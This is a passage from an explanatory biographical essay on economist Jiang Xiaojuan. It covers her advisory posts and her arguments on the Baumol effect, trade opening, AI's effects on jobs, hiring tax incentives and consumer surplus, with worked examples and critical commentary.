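Two months after Jiang became dean, the Chinese Public Administration Society also elected her as its head at its congress in Beijing on 8 January 2019. *Two LUSM Professors Elected as CPAS Council Members* (Wang, 2019) names Wang Lanming as the previous chair. English sources call the post either president or chairperson.

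The General Office of the State Council manages the society directly, and Xiao Jie, the State Council's secretary-general, addressed the congress. Jiang had been a deputy secretary-general until the previous year, so her election maintained her connection with the State Council. It also gave her standing among scholars of public administration, a field in which she had not trained.

At the congress, Peng Zongchao, the Party secretary of Jiang's school at Tsinghua, became a vice-chair, and nine of the school's professors joined the council, according to Tsinghua University's *Dean Jiang Xiaojuan Elected Chairperson of Chinese Public Administration Society (CPAS)* (2019). They were a small share of the council, which had 363 members, including 104 executive members, according to China University of Petroleum's *Dean Wang Xuedong Elected Director of CPAS Council* (2019). In a council that large,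 the officers and the General Office probably had most of the influence.

The society normally holds a congress every five years, but the next one came slightly early, on 27 February 2023. Jiang's presidency probably ended there. The congress also set up the society's first academic advisory committee, of up to 20 people, about half of them advisers and half members. The committee advises on the society's direction and major research topics, and recommends experts and research findings. It also guides projects that the State Council assigns to the society, according to Lanzhou University's *Professor Bao Guoxian was Appointed as A Member*. Jiang later headed the committee, but she may not have been its first head, since Lanzhou's account of its founding doesn't mention her.

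The committee's work on State Council projects is the most likely to matter, since it gives the committee a say in research the government has requested. But the committee has no authority over how officials use the results.

Jiang's other positions brought her back to where she had worked before 2004. By December 2024 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, was describing her as a professor at UCASS. The 2019 biography had already listed her as a professor and research fellow at CASS while she was dean. She is also president of the Chinese Society of Industrial Economics, which is in her original field. Neither the presidency nor the UCASS professorship carries government power.

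Jiang's newest post, director of the national data expert advisory committee (国家数据专家咨询委员会), is the one closest to current policy. On 6 November 2026 she spoke at a session on consumption at the Hongqiao International Economic Forum in Shanghai, which the commerce ministry hosted. *江小涓：AI带来经济增长新动能，还带来便利与平权* (一行, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai, lists the committee post alongside her titles of UCASS professor and former deputy secretary-general of the State Council.

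The report doesn't include information on who set up the committee or what it has advised on. The National Data Administration, the agency that China created in 2023 to coordinate data policy, most likely set it up, but that is a guess based on the committee's name. Such a committee would normally comment on draft policies and suggest research, and the agency would make the decisions. Jiang's influence as director depends on whether officials consult the committee before they have made up their minds.

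## Economic arguments since leaving government, including on artificial intelligence

### Slow services and digital technology

In September 2021 Liu He, then a vice-premier, told the World Internet Conference that China should use digital technology to overcome the Baumol effect. Few people in China knew the term, so Jiang, then dean at Tsinghua, wrote an essay explaining it. Pekingnology published an English translation on 31 October.

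The American economist William Baumol began developing the idea in the 1960s. Quartz's *China cites famous US economist to warn against low productivity* repeats a standard example, the symphony. An orchestra needs as long to play one today as it ever did, but musicians' pay has to rise with everyone else's or they will find other work. Services whose productivity grows slowly therefore become relatively more expensive.

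Suppose a factory worker makes 10 shirts a day, a teacher gives 5 lessons a day, and both earn 200 yuan. The labour costs 20 yuan per shirt and 40 yuan per lesson. New machines then let the factory worker make 20 shirts a day, and the wage doubles to 400 yuan. Schools have to match it to keep their teachers. The labour for a shirt still costs 20 yuan, but for a lesson it now costs 80, although the lesson is the same.

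The effect also slows growth. If output per worker rises by 4% a year in manufacturing and not at all in services, it rises by about 2% a year in an economy split evenly between the two. Once services are four-fifths of the economy, growth falls to 0.8%.

Jiang (2021), in *What's the Baumol Effect that Vice Premier Liu He recently mentioned*, thought this was already happening in China. Services overtook manufacturing in 2012 and passed half of the economy in 2015, while growth was slowing. She found that in many economies that went through the same change after the Second World War, growth tended to fall around the year services passed the halfway mark. Governments also face pressure, because public services use a lot of labour and cost more each year to provide at the same level.

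Her proposed cure is digital delivery. Services such as teaching are hard to mass-produce because a class consumes a lesson as the teacher gives it, and nobody can store it for later. Digital delivery removes that limit. Suppose an online course costs 100,000 yuan to make and 0.1 yuan for each student who watches it. With 1,000 students, the cost is about 100 yuan each, and with a million it is 0.2 yuan. Jiang argues that no manufacturing industry can match such economies of scale. Another of her examples is electronic security systems, which save on guards. In culture, online platforms have room for 14 million registered authors, and algorithms help them find readers.

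This works well for any part of a service that can be recorded. But more students also means more essays to mark, and nurses have to care for patients in person. As the recorded part gets cheaper, the personal part makes up more of the total cost, and the Baumol effect continues there. AI may also reduce the effect in some personal work, such as tutoring, but this will be harder in physical care.

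The diagnosis is also in some doubt. Productivity had recently grown faster in China's services than in its manufacturing, according to estimates in a research summary on VoxChina, a site about the Chinese economy. This supports Jiang's optimism about services but makes it harder to blame services for the slowdown.

Jiang ends the essay by arguing that policymakers should treat enjoyment as real demand. Her examples include culture that people consume purely for fun, and university degrees that families will pay for even if graduates earn no more than anyone else. China took from the Soviet Union an accounting system that treated only physical goods as productive, and she thinks the attitude has survived.

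### Opening-up that starts at home

In a speech at a Peking University symposium on 22 November 2025, Jiang discussed institutional opening-up, which means going beyond tariff cuts to bring domestic rules into line with demanding international trade agreements. Her reference point was the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement that China applied to join in September 2021. It covers areas that most governments regard as domestic policy, such as state-owned firms, labour protection and cross-border data.

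The East is Read published a translation that Jiang authorised but didn't review. In it, she mainly argues that China can't open faster than it reforms, because trade spreads and enlarges problems at home. In the 1980s and 1990s, the government held energy and raw material prices down. Firms used too much of both and exported large amounts of energy-intensive goods, which worsened domestic shortages and left the pollution in China. The government eventually had to tighten trade controls.

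Suppose, for example, that the energy in a tonne of metal is worth 1,000 yuan on the world market but costs a Chinese smelter 600. The smelter can export the metal at a price that covers only 800 yuan of energy and still make 200 yuan, but the country has then sold energy worth 1,000 yuan for 800.

Jiang applies the same reasoning to companies. State firms that put expansion ahead of risk control at home will lose public money abroad in the same way. Private owners who don't trust the law to protect their property will move capital out of the country, and the authorities may then have to bring back capital controls.

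The energy case is a good argument for freeing prices before trade. It is weaker support for putting domestic reform first in general, since a government can always find another reform to finish before it opens up. Before China joined the WTO, Jiang hoped that outside commitments would advance reform, and she doesn't explain why CPTPP talks couldn't do the same. She does think some foreign demands are unreasonable and that China should contest them.

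The other half of the speech is about the direction of trade, investment and technology flows. China long encouraged exports, inward investment and technology from abroad, and restricted or neglected imports, outward investment and the transfer of its own technology. Jiang considers this policy reasonable for a country short of capital and technology, which China no longer is. She now considers imports as important as exports, because they bring in resources and make domestic industries more competitive, and outward investment as important as inward investment. According to the translators' introduction, she calls for China to share more of its technology, but her own words refer more narrowly to Chinese firms that use their technological strengths to invest abroad.

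### AI firms and their investors

At a quantitative investment industry conference on 15 October 2026, Jiang said AI had progressed far more than experts in the field expected, according to the original report in the China Securities Journal (2026). She said AI had gone from helping with data to being a central part of the work in drug research, materials and astronomy. She was more cautious about the results, saying that AI speeds up drug discovery and design but clinical trials must still follow, and that if many firms pursue similar targets, they may simply end up competing with each other.

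She also argued that AI firms are increasingly global from the start. Chinese companies used to develop their products and grow at home before going abroad, whereas many AI start-ups immediately organise research and look for customers worldwide. Jiang attributed this to open-source communities, which spread technology quickly, and to costs, because a finished model can serve far more users. Like an online course, a model has a high initial cost that can be spread over a large market. The comparison isn't exact, because every answer a model gives uses computing power, so an AI firm's costs grow with its customers.

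Investment is also concentrating in the leading AI firms, and large technology companies have become major investors themselves. They can offer a start-up chips, cloud services and places to use its product, and in return they want access to its models and data. Jiang warned that a start-up relying too heavily on one such company may have little room to develop independently. If the investor also supplies the computing and brings in most of the customers, a start-up that wants to work with a rival could lose its funding, its computing and most of its customers at once. Jiang recommended watching how open and competitive the market is, but the report does not include a specific rule she would adopt.

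### Jobs and the film example

Jiang discussed employment at the Bund Summit, a conference held in Shanghai from 19 to 22 October. Her panel met on 20 October, according to the Shanghai Securities News report *周小川、Jason FURMAN等共话AI产生的宏观影响* (常, 2026). The fullest account of her remarks is a repost by the online finance column 经济学家圈 (2026), which credits another outlet, 金融一线.

Jiang said the damage AI was doing to jobs was not yet very serious. It was mostly taking over repetitive and predictable office work, so junior white-collar staff were affected most, and large-scale layoffs had not begun.

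Other evidence from 2026 mostly supports the same view of who is affected. Peking University economist Zhang Dandan says employers are cutting entry-level hiring more than existing staff, according to Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026). Caixin Global's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that AI-related hiring on the recruitment platform Zhaopin has surged since late 2022, while openings in editing and customer service have fallen. Cai Fang, a leading labour economist, told the same summit that the shock had not reached the macroeconomic data but was visible in some hiring figures, according to Yicai.

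This makes the absence of mass layoffs less reassuring. A company that stops recruiting graduates lays nobody off, and the graduates may never learn which jobs they lost to AI. Some workers have been laid off too. In *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, Chan and Fu (2026) describe a Beijing programmer whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later he lost his job, along with about 160 colleagues. Chan and Fu call such cases increasingly common, though one company's layoffs don't show how common. Caixin reported that by early December Jia Kang, a former head of the finance ministry's research institute, was calling AI's blow to employment an established fact.

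Yuan Zhenshan, a commentator in *Science and Technology Daily*, cites a Tsinghua report that puts AI's "replacement rate" at 92% for legal clerks and 87% for junior programmers. These figures probably estimate how much of the work AI could do, since they can't be shares of jobs already lost.

Jiang cited the film and television industry as grounds for optimism. She said AI had replaced much of the work in making long films and series, and employment there had fallen from 1.3 million to 700,000. Short dramas had meanwhile added more than 1 million jobs, leaving the industry with a net gain of at least 400,000. She added that the gains were widely shared, because ordinary people could earn some money by making something for an audience of a few thousand.

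That last detail weakens the table's comparison of the 1 million new jobs with the 600,000 lost ones. A person who earns a little from a few thousand viewers may count as employed, but isn't doing the same job as a full-time film editor.

| Work in an average new job, as a share of an old one | Change in total work, in old jobs |
|---|---|
| 100% | +400,000 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 30% | −300,000 |

The same calculation applies to pay. If the new jobs pay on average less than 60% of what the old ones did, the industry's workers earn less in total than before. The account of Jiang's speech has no figures on hours, pay or contracts, and no dates or source for the job counts, so readers can't tell from it which row is closest to the truth. People whose income depends on views and short contracts also often lack the social insurance that comes with a regular job.

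AI probably didn't cause both changes, either. Short dramas took off in China in the early 2020s, before AI could generate usable video. As viewers switched from long series to short ones on their phones, jobs would have disappeared in one branch and appeared in the other even without AI. AI probably made short dramas cheaper and let more people try making them, but it can't account for the whole million.

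In June 2026, Jiang herself had given a reason not to generalise from film. She told a forum that a textile worker who lost a job in the past could find similar work in another industry, whereas AI removes the same job from every industry at once and the new jobs need different skills, Caixin reported. Film may be an exception because a camera operator can shoot short dramas instead, while a junior accountant has no equivalent alternative.

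### Taxing machines and hiring people

Jiang expects the effect on jobs to grow, and thinks better unemployment relief won't be enough. At the summit she proposed changing the tax system to favour companies that keep or add jobs. Companies can get refunds or other relief on value-added tax (VAT) when they buy equipment, but they have no comparable stable, built-in incentive to hire people.

VAT is a tax on sales, and a company can subtract the VAT it has paid to its suppliers. A firm that buys a machine for 1 million yuan pays another 130,000 in VAT at the 13% rate, then gets it back through lower VAT on its sales or, in some cases, as a refund. A firm that spends 1 million yuan on wages has no VAT to reclaim.

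But this difference alone doesn't make the machine cheaper, since both firms end up paying 1 million yuan. The bias comes from other rules. Employers pay social insurance contributions on top of wages, often around a quarter of the wage, while faster write-offs for equipment reduce tax on profits. Jiang's conclusion is therefore stronger than her VAT example. According to Yicai, former US treasury secretary Robert Rubin argued more broadly at the same summit that labour faces much higher tax rates than capital, so governments will also lose revenue if AI shifts income from workers to investors.

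A hiring incentive also rewards employers for hiring they would have done anyway. If the government pays 10,000 yuan per recruit and nine in ten would have been hired without the payment, each additional job costs 100,000 yuan. The idea predates Jiang's speech. According to Lawfare, an official suggested tax incentives as part of an "AI + Employment" plan during the 2025 meetings of the national legislature and its advisory body.

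In June Jiang had gone further, telling the Caixin Summer Summit that governments should put social safety nets ahead of simply investing more in AI. She also raised the possibility of an "AI substitution tax", according to Caixin Global's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026). Her reason was that earlier technologies assisted people, while AI can act by itself. Such a tax needs a way to count the workers AI has replaced. Counting layoffs would miss the companies that have quietly stopped hiring juniors, which seems to be where most of the damage is. Li Xuhong, a tax scholar, would rather improve existing taxes first, according to the China Business Journal.

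Cai Fang's remedies depend less on changing what employers do. *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) lists living wages, lifelong training and basic pensions for all older people, whether or not they have paid in. These would also reach people whom employers would not hire even with a tax incentive, but the government would have to pay for them.

The State Council's General Office issued its own opinion on AI and employment that October. It encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them move to other work. *Economic Daily* (2026) says the idea had not appeared in a national policy document before. Jiang had been arguing for more protection since at least June, but so had others, and there is no evidence that she shaped the text.

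### Consumption and gains outside GDP

On 6 November, at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai, Jiang returned to the value of services. She argued that AI raises both supply and demand. Older digital systems matched products to wants that consumers had already shown, while AI can also infer wants they haven't expressed. It then helps manufacturers design and deliver small batches quickly enough to meet short-lived trends.

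一行 reports that she also described gains that GDP can't measure, such as booking a ticket without queuing or reading news online for free. These create consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay and what they do pay. A reader who would pay 300 yuan a year for news but subscribes to a newspaper for 200 has a surplus of 100, while GDP counts the 200. If the same news becomes free online, the surplus rises to 300 and the 200 yuan of spending disappears from GDP.

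Jiang is right that GDP misses the reader's gain. But the 200 yuan once paid journalists and printers, so part of that gain is income that others have lost. Governments also can't pay nurses' wages out of consumer surplus, which limits how far free services can relieve the pressure that the Baumol effect puts on public budgets.

She gave equal weight to what the report calls the good of equal access, meaning that AI lets ordinary people take part in kinds of consumption and creative work once open mainly to people with high incomes or a lot of education. The film example is more convincing as an argument for access than as a claim about job numbers, because someone who makes a short film for a few thousand viewers gains something even if it never becomes a living.

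A harder problem is that people may not have the money to buy what AI helps to sell. Bao (2026), in *AI Boom Could Undermine China’s Push for Consumption-Led Growth, Economists Warn*, reports the concern that AI will increase supply while weakening wages, demand and prices. Better recommendations don't replace a household's lost salary. Jiang's proposals on tax and social insurance address this problem better than anything in her account of consumption.

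### Rules for data and AI

Jiang's comments on regulation are more general than those on tax. In the Baumol essay, she said that governments and society should focus their supervision of online services on harmful content, such as rumours, slander and invasions of privacy. In the 2025 speech, she wanted countries to cooperate more on cross-border data, electronic payments and cybersecurity. In October 2026, she advised companies going abroad to consider each market's data and privacy rules when designing products, and asked the government to make it easier for technology and skilled people to move in both directions, within the law.

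In her broadest statement, an August 2026 essay for Caixin, she separates questions that facts can settle, such as whether AI writes code well, from those on which people will go on disagreeing because their experiences and values differ. Her examples of the second kind include whether AI's replacement of workers stops being a worry once the unemployed have basic social security, and whether flexible platform work suits people better than a steady factory job. She argues that because agreement on such questions is unlikely, compulsory rules should leave room for different groups to find their own ways of cooperating.

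This is close to her 1993 view that expertise can't settle which competing claim should win. It is less useful where one group's choice harms another, as when a company's use of AI puts its staff out of work. Jiang seems willing to have someone steer in that case, since she urged caution in developing AI that only saves labour, according to the headline of a March 2026 Caixin article. None of this is evidence of her view on safety rules for the most capable AI models.
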